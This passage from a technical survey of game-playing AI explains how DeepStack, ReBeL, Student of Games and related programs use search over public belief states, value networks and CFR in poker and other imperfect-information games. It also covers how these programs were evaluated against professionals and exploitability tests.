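| The dealer turns up cards | remove every hand that contains one of them | replace with the values that the last solution gives for these cards |
| The opponent acts | no change | no change |

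The last row is surprising, since a bet is evidence about the bettor's hand. DeepStack's own range does not change because it depends only on DeepStack's policy and the public cards. The opponent's values can stay the same because they already allow for the opponent's best action with each hand.

The game Coin Toss shows how this works. The owner of a coin either sells it or lets the other player guess its side for a $1 stake. Suppose the guesser's stored values for the owner are the sale values, $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. When the owner plays, the guesser keeps those values and looks for a policy that gives the owner no more than the stored value for either side. Guessing heads with probability *p* gives the owner 1 − 2*p* with heads and 2*p* − 1 with tails, so the only such policy is *p* = 1/4, the equilibrium. The guesser doesn't need to estimate how often an owner with heads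 would play, only to ensure that playing earns the owner no more than the best alternative would have.

Moravčík and colleagues prove that this works in general. It also removes the need to round bets. If the opponent bets an amount that DeepStack's last solution did not include, the stored values still apply, and the next solution starts from the real pot.

### One decision from start to finish

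Suppose DeepStack has to act in the second betting round, after the flop. It goes through these steps:

1. It builds a tree of possible continuations to the end of the round. For its own next action, the tree includes folding, calling, betting half the pot, betting the pot and betting everything. Later actions have only one bet size besides all-in.
2. It adds the gadget game's opening choice, with the stored values as the fixed payoffs.
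3. It runs 1,000 iterations of CFR. In each iteration, it works out both players' ranges at every point where the tree stops, passes them to the network, and uses the resulting values to update the regrets.
4. It averages the policies from the last 500 iterations.
5. It draws an action at random, using the probabilities for the hand it actually holds, and updates the two lists.

The opponent's range appears only inside the solver. On each iteration, regret matching sets how often the opponent enters with each hand, and these probabilities serve as the opponent's range. The opponent enters more often with hands that gain by entering, so those hands count for more in the next policy.

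At its first decision in a round, when the tree is largest, DeepStack takes a shortcut by using an estimate of the opponent's range from its last solution. If the opponent has already acted in the new round, DeepStack deals the opponent's hand from a mixture of 90% the estimate and 10% a uniform distribution, which is still safe. If DeepStack acts first, it forces the opponent to enter the subgame 90% of the time with a hand drawn from the estimate. Forcing entry speeds up the calculation but gives up the gadget game's guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

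### Why the solver needs new values at every iteration

DeepStack has to re-evaluate positions at the edge of its search as the solver adjusts the policies, because the value of a hand depends on both players' ranges, which change with the policies. A chess program can evaluate such a position once and keep the result. In the CFR run on Kuhn poker, when the second player held the queen and faced a bet, the probability that the opponent held the jack was 1/2 in the first two iterations and 1/3 in the third. With the best reply, the queen's value therefore fell from 0 to −2/3 of a chip. A lookahead that stopped at the bet would need the new value each time.

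DeepStack's network takes as input a public belief state, which consists of the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges. The network outputs a value for every hand that either player could hold. Moravčík and colleagues describe the input as a small poker game with its own stakes and probabilities of being dealt each hand.

Limiting the lookahead to four actions reduces the game to at most 10¹⁷ decision points. Limiting the bet sizes too reduces it to about 10⁷, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds. DeepStack averaged three seconds per action in its match against professionals, who averaged 15.

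How far DeepStack looks ahead depends on the betting round. Before the flop, 22,100 combinations of public cards can come next, and evaluating them all at each iteration would be too slow. DeepStack therefore uses an auxiliary network to estimate their average value for the first 980 iterations, and evaluates every flop only in the last 20. In the third round, it solves to the end of the game but groups similar hands in the final round. Once play reaches the final round, it needs neither a network nor grouping.

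*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) stops a search early without giving ranges to a network. When the search reaches its limit, the opponent chooses among several policies for the rest of the game, so a policy that does well against only one of them scores badly. The resulting program ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and beat two earlier top programs.

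### The network and its training

Each of the two main networks has seven hidden layers of 500 units. One estimates values just after the flop and the other just after the fourth public card, the turn. To make the input smaller, DeepStack sorts hands into 1,000 clusters of similar strength and potential and adds up the probabilities in each cluster. It converts the output back into a value for each hand, as a fraction of the pot.

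A final calculation makes the values consistent with a zero-sum game. Suppose the raw outputs, averaged over each player's range, are +0.30 of the pot for one player and −0.20 for the other. These averages should sum to zero but sum to 0.10, so DeepStack subtracts half of that, 0.05, from every value for both players. The averages become +0.25 and −0.25.

Training worked backwards from the end of the game. The researchers generated 10 million random situations after the turn, solved each with CFR+ and trained the turn network to reproduce the resulting values. This took more than 175 core-years. They then generated 1 million situations after the flop and solved them using the turn network to estimate values at the edge of the lookahead, so any errors in that network carried over into the flop network's training data.

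The flop network's average Huber loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.034 on new situations and 0.008 on its training set. The gap was smaller for the turn network, which had ten times as much data. Its loss was 0.026 on new situations and 0.016 on its training set. These losses may overstate the errors, because a poker situation can have several equilibria that give individual hands different values, and the network may have learned the values of a different equilibrium from the one the solver found.

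### The error bound and what voids it

Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's error is below ε and each solution uses *T* iterations of CFR, the exploitability of the whole policy is less than

$$k_1\,\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. The supplement to their paper gives a version that counts decisions. After *d* of them, the error from the network is multiplied by at most 2*d* + 1, so mistakes add up over a hand but do not compound.

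The bound assumes a lookahead with every legal action. DeepStack's lookahead has only a few bet sizes, so the bound does not apply to the program that played the match. The researchers measured the effect of limiting the bet sizes in 100 random situations from the last betting round. With only a pot-sized bet and all-in, the total error in the hand values averaged 25.5 mbb/game. Adding bets of half the pot and twice the pot made the tree six times as large and reduced the error only to 21.0.

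DeepStack also departs from the theorem by storing the opponent's values from the solver's own self-play, whereas the proof requires the values that an opponent could earn by playing a best response. In tests on smaller games, policies computed with the self-play values were generally less exploitable, though the researchers had no proof of this.

Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) warns that wrong predictions could produce a highly exploitable policy. The theorem gives no figure for DeepStack's exploitability in hold'em, so the evidence has to come from testing.

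### The match against professionals

In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries, recruited with help from the International Federation of Poker. Each was asked to play 3,000 hands within four weeks, but only 11 did, one of them after the deadline. DeepStack won by 492 ± 220 mbb/game (95% confidence interval).

The researchers reduced the effect of luck with the method from *AIVAT* (2016). For every card the dealer turned up and every random choice DeepStack made, they compared the estimated value of what happened with the average over everything that could have happened, and subtracted the difference from the result. Because these differences average out to zero, the method does not favour either side, even if the value estimates are poor. The estimates came from DeepStack's own network, and the more accurate they are, the more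 noise the method removes. The method also averages over the other hands DeepStack could have held while playing the same way, since the opponent could not have told them apart.

The adjusted result was 486 ± 40 mbb/game. Narrowing the interval that much by playing more would have taken about thirty times as many hands. Martin Sturc, the best of the players who finished, beat DeepStack by 515 ± 575 mbb/game before adjustment, but the adjusted estimate was a loss of 70 ± 119. DeepStack's lead over each of the other ten finishers was statistically significant.

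This kind of adjustment is trustworthy only if the value estimates are fixed before the match. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted the estimates afterwards to 10,000 hands from a six-player experiment and made all 14 participants appear to win by more than 2,000 mbb/game. They know of no published result that broke this rule, and DeepStack's network was trained before play.

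The overall margin still overstates how well DeepStack did against serious opposition. It beat the 11 players who finished by 394 mbb/game. Its margin against the other 22 works out at about 740 mbb/game, nearly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Six of them stopped after fewer than 100 hands. Only the top three finishers received prizes, so players who were far behind had little reason to continue or to concentrate.

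### Local best response

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a full no-limit policy. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), which finds a lower bound on exploitability by playing against a program whose action probabilities are known. LBR uses those probabilities and Bayes' rule to calculate the program's exact range, then picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again.

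Suppose the pot is *P*, there is no bet to call, and LBR considers betting *a*. Let *f* be the probability that the program folds, and *w* the probability that LBR has the better hand at the end if the program calls. The bet is worth

$$f P + (1 - f)\,\big[\,w\,(P + a) - (1 - w)\,a\,\big].$$

If the pot and the bet are both 100 chips, and *f* and *w* are both 40%, this comes to 52 chips. If LBR's hand would win half the time without a bet, checking is worth 50 chips, so LBR bets. Since LBR plays by the ordinary rules, it cannot win more on average than the worst-case opponent.

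Moravčík and colleagues compared DeepStack with three programs from the annual computer poker competition. Each of these had solved an abstraction in advance. The table shows the most that LBR won from each program across several settings:

| Program | LBR's best result (mbb/game) |
| --- | --- |
| Hyperborean (2014) | +4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | +4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | +3,302 |
| Folding every hand | +750 |
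| DeepStack | −383 |

The three competition programs would have lost far less to LBR by folding every hand. Most of their losses came from grouping hands. LBR won its 4,020 mbb/game from Slumbot using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the competition programs' abstractions almost always include, so rounding bet sizes cannot explain that loss. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept every hand separate but included only those two bets in its abstraction. It beat LBR by 536 mbb/game when LBR was limited to the same bets, and lost by 2,403 when LBR could use others.

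DeepStack considers each of its own hands separately and does not round the opponent's bets, which may explain why LBR lost to it in all four settings. One setting targeted the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its network. But LBR can miss weaknesses. It lost heavily to the program that kept hands separate, although a full best response limited to that program's two bet sizes could beat it by 90 mbb/game. The tests therefore show that DeepStack avoids the gross errors of the older programs, but not that it is close to an equilibrium.

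### Which program had the stronger evidence?

DeepStack's match ended a month before Libratus's began, yet Brown and Sandholm called Libratus the "first - and so far only" program to defeat top professionals. In their paper on Libratus, they object that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game and that nobody had shown DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs. Libratus had beaten specialists and the leading earlier program.

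The match results support the objection about opponents. Two of the 11 finishers lost by more than 1,000 mbb/game after the adjustment for luck, which is worse than folding every hand. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) found in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* that many of the human players' strategies were far from sound. One co-author, Noam Brown, built Libratus with Sandholm, but the hand records are public, so anyone can check the finding.

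Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, conceded that Libratus had faced better players, according to Financial Advisor's *A Computer Just Beat Poker Pros, Achieving a Major AI Milestone*. But he questioned whether people play at their best after nearly a month of continuous poker. The article also notes that DeepStack's margin was three times as large, but the opponents differed too much for the margins to be a useful comparison. Among the players who finished their matches against DeepStack, the six best lost by 154 mbb/game on average, close to the 147 that the specialists lost to Libratus. This comparison favours DeepStack's opponents because those six were selected by their results.

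Moravčík and colleagues have a better answer about the lack of matches against other programs. Such matches are a poor guide to exploitability. For example, Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 competition, but LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1. DeepStack was built to be hard to exploit, and LBR tests this more directly than a match does. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in smaller games.

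Zarick and colleagues later ran the missing comparison with their own reimplementation of DeepStack. Its networks had lower errors than the original's after the flop and turn, and LBR lost to it by 536 mbb/game. But the reimplementation lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb/game over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 40. The loss could be bad luck, but the result rules out a win as large as DeepStack's LBR results might have suggested.

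They then improved the design and called the result Supremus. It uses more bet sizes, a faster solver and a network for the last betting round, and its flop network was trained on five times as much data. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/game, with a standard error of 44, and LBR lost to it by 951 mbb/game. Supremus kept the same kind of network and re-solving method, so DeepStack's weakness against Slumbot probably came from how accurately it carried out the idea rather than from the idea itself.

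There was therefore better evidence for Libratus than for DeepStack that it could beat the strongest humans. The evidence for DeepStack was better on withstanding a deliberate search for weaknesses in the full game, although LBR's failure to find any is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The weakness of training on random beliefs

A random generator produced DeepStack's training situations. To create a range, it sorted all possible hands by their chance of beating a random hand and split them into a weaker and a stronger half. It gave the weaker half a random share of the probability and the stronger half the rest. It then repeated this process within each half until every hand had its own probability.

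Moravčík and colleagues wanted to cover any range that CFR might pass through while solving, including many that a good policy would never produce. But few ranges made this way are likely to resemble those in real play. With four public cards, 1,128 private hands are possible, yet the repeated splitting is so uneven that two draws from a generated range give the same hand about one time in sixty. Sorting by strength also separates hands that players treat alike. A player might bet the turn with very strong hands and with hands one card short of a flush, but the generator would produce a range containing both only by chance.

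The network therefore learns about many situations it will never need. Its reported errors are averages over random situations, so they do not show how accurate it is on the ranges that matter in play. The generator also depends on knowledge of poker, since it needs a ranking of hands by strength and draws pot sizes from a distribution modelled on older programs.

More data can make up for much of this in hold'em. Supremus trained on the same kind of random ranges, with 20 million situations after the turn and 5 million after the flop. Its loss on new flop situations was 0.011, a third of DeepStack's. For comparison, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that learned from self-play, beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/game in 2022. The uncertainty in the two results is too large to tell which program did better against Slumbot.

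Random generation becomes less practical as the hidden information grows, because a fixed number of samples covers less of the possible beliefs. It is also harder in games with no obvious equivalent of hand strength. Brown and colleagues replaced the generator with self-play, so the network trains on belief states from the program's own search.

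## Self-play learning over public belief states: ReBeL and its successors

DeepStack's network learned from randomly generated belief states. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from randomly placed stones, since most of the resulting positions would never come up in play. Their program, ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), instead generates its training data through self-play with search, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. In a game without hidden information, ReBeL differs from AlphaZero mainly in its search method.

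### The training loop

ReBeL begins with an untrained value network and repeats the following steps:

1. It takes a public belief state, at first the one at the start of the game, and builds the subgame that follows, down to a fixed depth. In hold'em, the subgame ends with the current betting round.
2. It runs CFR on this subgame. At each iteration, it works out the belief state at every point where the subgame stops and asks the network for values there.
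3. It averages the values that CFR found for each private hand at the starting belief state, and stores them as a training example.
4. It picks one of the CFR iterations at random and uses the policies from that iteration to play through to the end of the subgame.
5. It makes the belief state there the new starting point and returns to step 1, until the game is over.

In the last subgame of a hand, CFR uses the real payoffs and needs no network, so its values are accurate from the start of training. As the network learns these values, the values one step earlier in the hand become accurate too, and so on back to the start of the hand. DeepStack's training also worked backwards, but it used a separate network for each stage.

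The random choice in step 4 matters because CFR queries the network at every iteration, including early ones with poor policies, so the network must also be accurate for the beliefs those policies produce. ReBeL also makes one randomly chosen player take a random action 25% of the time. The other player follows the policy, because positions reached only if both players deviate have no effect on the solution.

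Brown and colleagues prove that if *T* iterations of CFR are run in each subgame, the error in the learned values is at most *C*/√*T* for any belief state that could come up in play, where *C* depends on the game. The proof assumes an ideal network that stores the latest value for each belief state exactly, whereas a real network has to generalise from similar states.

A second, optional network learns the policies and gives CFR a better starting point. Li and colleagues used ReBeL's loop and exploration rate to train the value network in RL-CFR, their program that learns which bet sizes to consider.

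### Why the network values every hand

Although a public belief state has a single value for each player, ReBeL's network gives a value for every hand because CFR calculates regrets separately for each hand. An average over all hands would not show whether a bet is better with the king or the jack.

These values also show how the single value changes with the belief. Take the guessing part of Coin Toss, where the coin's owner loses $1 to a correct guess and wins $1 from a wrong one. If the public probability of heads is *p*, the owner averages 1 − 2*p* when the guess is heads and 2*p* − 1 when it is tails. The guesser chooses whichever is lower, so the owner's value is

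$$V(p) = \min(1 - 2p,\; 2p - 1).$$

The graph of *V* is shaped like a tent, with a peak of 0 at *p* = 1/2 and a value of −1 at both ends. A player's value is always a concave function of that player's own range, because it is the lowest of a set of straight lines, one for each policy the opponent could use.

At *p* = 0.6, the guesser says heads. The owner gets −1 with heads and +1 with tails, for an average of −0.2. The graph at this point follows the line 1 − 2*p*. Extending that line gives −1 at *p* = 1, where the coin is certainly heads, and +1 at *p* = 0, where it is certainly tails. These are the owner's values for heads and tails. Brown and colleagues prove more generally that the value of a hand is the value of the belief state plus the slope in the direction of that hand. CFR's search is then similar to gradient ascent.

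A network with a single output would be enough in principle, because a program could calculate the slopes from it. Brown and colleagues suggest this for games with billions of possible private states, where a list of values would be too long.

The peak of the tent has no single slope. At *p* = 1/2, every guess does equally well, and the owner's value for heads can be anything from −1 to +1 depending on how often the guesser says heads. This does not harm training, because the average of valid slopes is also a valid slope. During play, however, the guesser can no longer work out what to do from the value of the belief state.

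### Results in hold'em and Liar's Dice

ReBeL's hold'em program relied on much less poker knowledge than earlier programs. It did not group hands, and it used a single value network for the whole game. The network's input included 1,326 probabilities for each player, one for each possible two-card hand. People still chose the program's bet sizes, which limited it to nine actions per decision. Generating the training data took 90 machines with eight graphics processors each.

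The table gives its results in mbb/game, with standard errors where available, next to those of other programs against the same opponents.

| Opponent | ReBeL | Another program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slumbot | +45 ± 5 | Supremus: +176 ± 44 |
| Baby Tartanian8 | +9 ± 4 | Libratus: +63 ± 14 |
| Local best response | +881 ± 94 | DeepStack: +383 |
| Dong Kim | +165 ± 69 | Libratus: +29 ± 78 |

Dong Kim, who had lost the least of the four professionals who played Libratus, played 7,500 hands against ReBeL. He played from home, up to four hands at a time, and earned between $0.75 and $2 per hand depending on how well he did. After Brown and colleagues adjusted for luck, ReBeL's margin was 2.4 standard errors above zero, good evidence that ReBeL was the better player. The margins of ReBeL and Libratus against Kim differ by only 1.3 standard errors, which is not good evidence that ReBeL was better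 than Libratus.

The hold'em results show that a program can beat a top professional without grouping hands or using a hand-designed generator of ranges, and ReBeL did so taking less than two seconds per hand on average. They are not evidence that self-play leads to a stronger player, because Libratus did much better than ReBeL against Baby Tartanian8, and Supremus, which trained on random ranges, did better than ReBeL against Slumbot.

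Brown and colleagues tested the training method more directly on a version of hold'em that starts in the third betting round. It has about 2 × 10¹¹ information sets, and they measured exploitability for one set of public cards. ReBeL's strategy was about as exploitable as one computed with 125 iterations of CFR on the full game, while strong poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. A network trained on uniformly random belief states learned nothing useful, but this does not rule out training the way DeepStack did, because DeepStack's generator favoured more realistic ranges.

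The second game was Liar's Dice. Two players roll dice in secret, then take turns making higher and higher claims about how many of their combined dice show a certain face. The highest face is wild. The game ends when a player challenges the last claim, and the challenger wins if it was false.

| Dice per player | Exploitability of CFR on the full game | Exploitability of ReBeL |
| --- | --- | --- |
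| One with five faces | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| One with six faces | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Two with three faces | 0.002 | 0.017 |

Both methods used 1,024 iterations, but ReBeL looked only two actions ahead. ReBeL's figures are upper bounds, because Brown and colleagues estimated its policy from 1,024 sampled games. Full-game CFR is clearly better where it is feasible, but it soon requires too much computation as the game grows.

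ReBeL's convergence proof does not cover the version that played hold'em. In the version with a proof, the beliefs at the end of the subgame come from CFR's current policies, which can swing widely even late in a run. The hold'em program instead used beliefs from the average policies, which stabilise, so the network has fewer beliefs to learn. CFR still needs values for the current policies, and on iteration *t* the program estimated them as *t* times the network's latest output minus *t* − 1 times its previous one. Nobody has proved that this converges when the search stops early, although it did in every test on the third-round game. The version with a proof lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3 mbb/game, while the other won by 9.

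*BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) used ReBeL as a standard opponent in two-player hold'em. After training on 5 million samples, ReBeL played against two self-play methods that do not search. These methods trained on 10 million samples and typically failed to break even. The comparison favours ReBeL in one respect, because ReBeL uses the rules of the game to look ahead and does much more computing for each sample.

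### How the belief game differs from the original

ReBeL's training treats the original game as equivalent to a belief game (also called the referee game), in which players announce their policies. Sokota and colleagues prove that the two games have the same value, but that an equilibrium of the belief game can be a poor policy in the original game, which they call the non-correspondence problem.

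Their first example is a modified rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. In the belief game, player 1 announces the equilibrium mixture of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Player 2 hears this before replying, and every reply has an average payoff of 0. Always playing rock is therefore a best reply, and the two policies are an equilibrium of the belief game. Player 1 cannot exploit this by announcing more paper, because player 2 would hear it and switch to scissors.

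In the original game, players make no announcements, so player 1 can win a point per game by always playing paper against a player 2 who always plays rock. Sokota and colleagues say that the announcements let the later player "slack off". Player 2 is in the same position as the guesser at the peak of the tent, where knowing the value does not reveal the right policy.

Both players' policies can fail in this way at once. Sokota and colleagues prove this with a rigged version of matching pennies:

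- Red secretly decides whether the game is fair or rigged.
- Without knowing which it is, Blue picks heads, picks tails or stays out. If Blue stays out, neither player wins anything.
- If Blue plays and the game is rigged, Red wins 1.
- If the game is fair, Red picks heads or tails without seeing Blue's pick. Blue wins 1 if they match, and Red wins 1 if they do not.

One equilibrium of the belief game has Red announce a fair game, Blue announce an even mixture of heads and tails, and Red then announce heads. Both players average 0, and neither can gain by announcing something else. If Red announced any chance of rigging the game, Blue would stay out. If Blue announced an uneven mixture, Red would pick the less likely side.

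Without the announcements, both policies are as exploitable as possible. Blue never stays out, so a Red who always rigs the game wins 1 every time. Red always plays fair and picks heads, so a Blue who always picks heads also wins 1 every time. Blue's only equilibrium policy in the original game is to stay out.

The mismatch affects how a program should choose its actions when the opponent has not announced a policy. ReBeL's value network remains valid because the values are the same in both games.

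### Playing from a random iteration

Brown and colleagues recognised this difficulty. Suppose ReBeL is player 2 in modified rock-paper-scissors and calculates that player 1 plays 40.01% rock, 40% paper and 19.99% scissors. Paper is the best reply by 0.0005 of a point, so a program that chose the best reply to this calculated strategy would always play paper. An opponent who expected this could play scissors and win two points every time.

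To prevent this, ReBeL uses the same procedure in play as in training, instead of a gadget game. It runs CFR, picks one iteration at random, assumes that both players have followed that iteration's policies, and carries the resulting beliefs into its next search.

The table shows why this works in modified rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 updates its policy by regret matching, and player 2 plays the best response to each policy.

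| Iteration | Player 1's rock, paper, scissors | Player 2's best reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | rock |
| 2 | 20%, 80%, 0 | scissors |
| 3 | 87%, 13%, 0 | paper |
| 4 | 47%, 19%, 33% | rock |
| 5 | 51%, 38%, 11% | paper |

Each reply on its own is easy to beat, but a player 2 who picks one of the five rows at random plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, which is the equilibrium. The exact match after only five iterations is a coincidence. In general, the average gets closer to equilibrium as the number of iterations grows. The opponent may know the algorithm but cannot know which iteration player 2 picked.

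Brown and colleagues prove that this method approximates an equilibrium if the network is accurate and CFR runs for long enough. Choosing an iteration at random could select a very early one with a poor policy, so ReBeL uses linear CFR and makes later iterations proportionally more likely. The method would also work with DeepStack's kind of network.

Sokota and colleagues point out several drawbacks. After choosing an iteration, the program has to follow that iteration's policy to the end of the subgame, without searching again at its next decision. It must use the same number of iterations in play as in training, so it can't benefit from extra thinking time. A tiny change in the beliefs can also produce a completely different policy, which makes the policy harder for a network to learn.

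### Making the equilibrium unique

Sokota and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to change the players' goals slightly so that only one reply is best. Each player gets a small bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is α times the entropy of the player's policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. If action *a* is worth *q*(*a*), the best policy is then

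$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q(a')/\alpha}}.$$

This formula gives exactly one answer. Adding such a term to the objective is called regularisation. Sokota and colleagues prove that if regularisation makes the equilibrium unique in every subgame, the equilibrium of the belief game is also the equilibrium of the original game with the same bonuses.

In modified rock-paper-scissors with α = 0.1, player 1 announces about 41.3% rock, 38.6% paper and 20.1% scissors. Against this mixture, rock earns player 2 an average of 0.017 points, paper earns 0.010, and scissors loses 0.055. With these values, the formula gives player 2 the same mixture, so player 2 now loses out by choosing rock every time.

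With the bonuses, the policy is no longer an exact equilibrium of the game without them. In this example, an opponent who always plays rock can win 0.017 points per game from it. Sokota and colleagues prove that the exploitability is at most α*T*|log ε|, where *T* is the number of moves in the game and, with an entropy bonus, ε is one divided by the number of actions. That bound is 0.22 here, far above the true figure. A smaller α reduces both the bound and the true exploitability.

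With a bonus, the policy also changes smoothly as the belief changes, whereas without one, the best reply in matching pennies jumps from always picking one side to always picking the other as the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. A program can also search again at every decision and use as many iterations as time allows.

Sokota and colleagues tested the idea on the belief versions of modified rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker. In modified rock-paper-scissors without regularisation, exploitability fell towards zero in the belief game but stayed high in the original. With a fixed α, it settled at a low level in both. When they reduced α gradually, it fell towards zero in the original game too. The Kuhn poker results followed the same pattern in the original game. Both games are tiny, and the researchers left a comparison with ReBeL in larger games for future work.

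### Student of Games and regularised search in hold'em

ReBeL builds each subgame in full before solving it. This is practical in hold'em if each player has only a few bet sizes, but a position in Go has about 250 possible moves, so looking three moves ahead gives more than 15 million continuations. Student of Games, a program by several of DeepStack's creators, starts with a small tree and adds to it during the search. The same algorithm can therefore play chess and Go as well as poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose position they usually can't see.

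*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) uses a search method called growing-tree CFR, which alternates between running CFR on the current tree and expanding it. To expand the tree, it follows a line of play from the root and adds a new position where that line leaves the tree. It chooses moves along the line using both CFR's average policy and a rule from AlphaZero-style search that favours promising moves with few visits. In chess, which has no hidden cards, the public belief state is the position itself.

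Student of Games also gets its training data differently from ReBeL. Besides the positions that arise in self-play, it separately solves some of the belief states that CFR used the network to evaluate. When it plays, it uses fixed payoffs for the opponent, as DeepStack does, instead of picking a random iteration. *Student of Games* reports that the program beat Slumbot in hold'em and the best earlier program in Scotland Yard, and played chess and Go strongly. According to Yu, training used about as much specialised hardware as an AlphaZero baseline that ran 3,500 machine-learning chips at once.

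Regularised search has since moved beyond toy games. In *Entropy regularized subgame solving sequential Bayesian games with public actions*, Mohammadpour, Sokota and colleagues wrote GPU routines that solve subgames with an entropy bonus. In Liar's Dice and two-player hold'em, these routines ran ten to a hundred times faster than the methods used for comparison and needed much less memory.

The same researchers' 2026 program, Gravel, uses regularisation for search in two-player no-limit hold'em. It did significantly better against Slumbot than either ReBeL or Student of Games, with a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search budget. The result supports the argument that regularisation is practical as well as simpler, though a match against Slumbot does not measure exploitability.

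### PokaiTrainer

Yu's program, PokaiTrainer, adapts Student of Games to the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon. Each player has a team of six creatures, secretly chooses four for the battle and keeps two of them on the field at a time. Each turn, both players choose simultaneously from around a hundred options each. This gives about 10,000 combinations, and a single combination can have hundreds of random outcomes. In poker, by contrast, players act one at a time and the only randomness is in the deal of the cards.

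PokaiTrainer tracks only a few possibilities. Before the battle, the opponent could have chosen any of 15 sets of four creatures. Once the first two appear, at most six sets remain. Yu also assumes that the opponent knows everything about PokaiTrainer's team. This removes half of the hidden information and makes the program cautious, but it also means the program never tries to exploit what the opponent doesn't know.

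The creatures also have hidden statistics that affect their speed and strength. For each one, the program keeps probabilities for a short list of likely values. After a turn, it uses a game simulator to calculate how likely the observed damage and move order were under each value, then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Giving the network a summary of these beliefs raised the program's win rate by 8 to 12 percentage points.

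At each decision, PokaiTrainer solves a table of payoffs with CFR. It keeps one set of regrets for itself and a separate set for the opponent under each possible choice of four creatures. The simulator lists the likely outcomes of each combination of moves and their probabilities, and the network estimates the value of the resulting positions. The networks first learned to imitate human play from 122,804 games, then improved through 32 rounds of self-play. For some training examples, Yu mixed the solver's values with the result of the game, because a network that learns only from its own estimates can reinforce its errors.

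PokaiTrainer won 89 of 150 best-of-three matches on a public online ladder (59%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 67%). Its opponents' ratings averaged about 1,320, and its own mostly stayed between 1,350 and 1,400. It reached 1,492, which put it in the top 500, but dropped out of it within ten matches. It is therefore a good player, but well short of the level ReBeL reached in poker. It also used far less computing power than ReBeL, with self-play taking about 250 hours of graphics-processor time.

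Search accounted for most of its strength. A simple program that looked one turn ahead and counted material won 71% of its games against the policy networks playing without search. Yu then replaced CFR with decoupled UCT, a search method that does not compute an equilibrium. Instead, each player separately favours the moves that have done best so far. This version won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the original, so the two were about equally strong.

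The difference appeared only against an opponent that adapted. Yu built a version of local best response that had access to PokaiTrainer's policy and the hidden creatures. It won 83.6% of its games against the version of PokaiTrainer with decoupled UCT, but only 49.6% against the version with CFR. Local best response can miss weaknesses, so the 49.6% result does not prove that PokaiTrainer is close to an equilibrium. But the contrast shows that computing an equilibrium can make a program much harder to exploit without improving its results against ordinary opponents.

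More search helped less than expected. A version that took several times as long per decision won 59.6% of its games against the standard version, but on the ladder it won 60.0% of its matches, compared with 58.7% for the standard version. Further training also brought little improvement. The value network remained too optimistic early in the game, possibly because a single result is weak evidence of a position's value when each turn has hundreds of random outcomes.

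All the ladder matches used open team sheets, which reveal each creature's moves, abilities and items. Yu leaves unsolved the version with closed sheets, where the program would have to consider every plausible combination of these for each creature, along with its hidden statistics.

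## Where explicit beliefs stop scaling

DeepStack and ReBeL keep a probability for every hand a player could hold. This is practical in Texas hold'em because there are only 1,326 two-card hands, but other games have far more hidden possibilities. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, count the possibilities in Stratego, dou dizhu and Hanabi. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, do the same for Fog of War chess.

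| Game | Possibilities for one player | Combinations for all players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas hold'em, two players | 1,326 | 1.6 million |
| Four-card Omaha, two players | 270,725 | 5.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Fog of War chess, worst case | at least 2 × 10⁹ | at least 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Dou dizhu | | over 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Hanabi, five players | | over 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Stratego | over 10³³ | over 10⁶⁶ |

Omaha is poker with four private cards instead of two. Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game for three players, and Hanabi is a cooperative card game. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board. In Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king.

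The chess figures are for an extreme case, in which all the pawns are locked together in the middle of the board. Each side can then arrange its other eight pieces on its first three ranks in about 2 × 10⁹ ways. Real games rarely come near this number, because each player tries to find out where the other's pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games played by Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro, the average number of possible positions was 17,264.

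### What each step costs

Storing beliefs is the least demanding step. At four bytes per probability, both players' ranges need about 11 kilobytes in hold'em, 2 megabytes in Omaha and 16 gigabytes in the extreme chess case. In Stratego they would need nearly 10³⁴ bytes.

Feeding the beliefs to a network takes more computation. If the first layer has 500 units, as in DeepStack, and each unit connects to every probability, the layer needs 1.3 million connections in hold'em, 270 million in Omaha and 2 trillion in the extreme chess case. The network also has to output a value for every hand, and the solver needs new values whenever its policies change. In their work on depth-limited solving, Brown and colleagues estimate that the best poker algorithms need about 500 such updates per search. Monte Carlo CFR can change its policy millions of times in one search, so it is incompatible with this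 kind of network.

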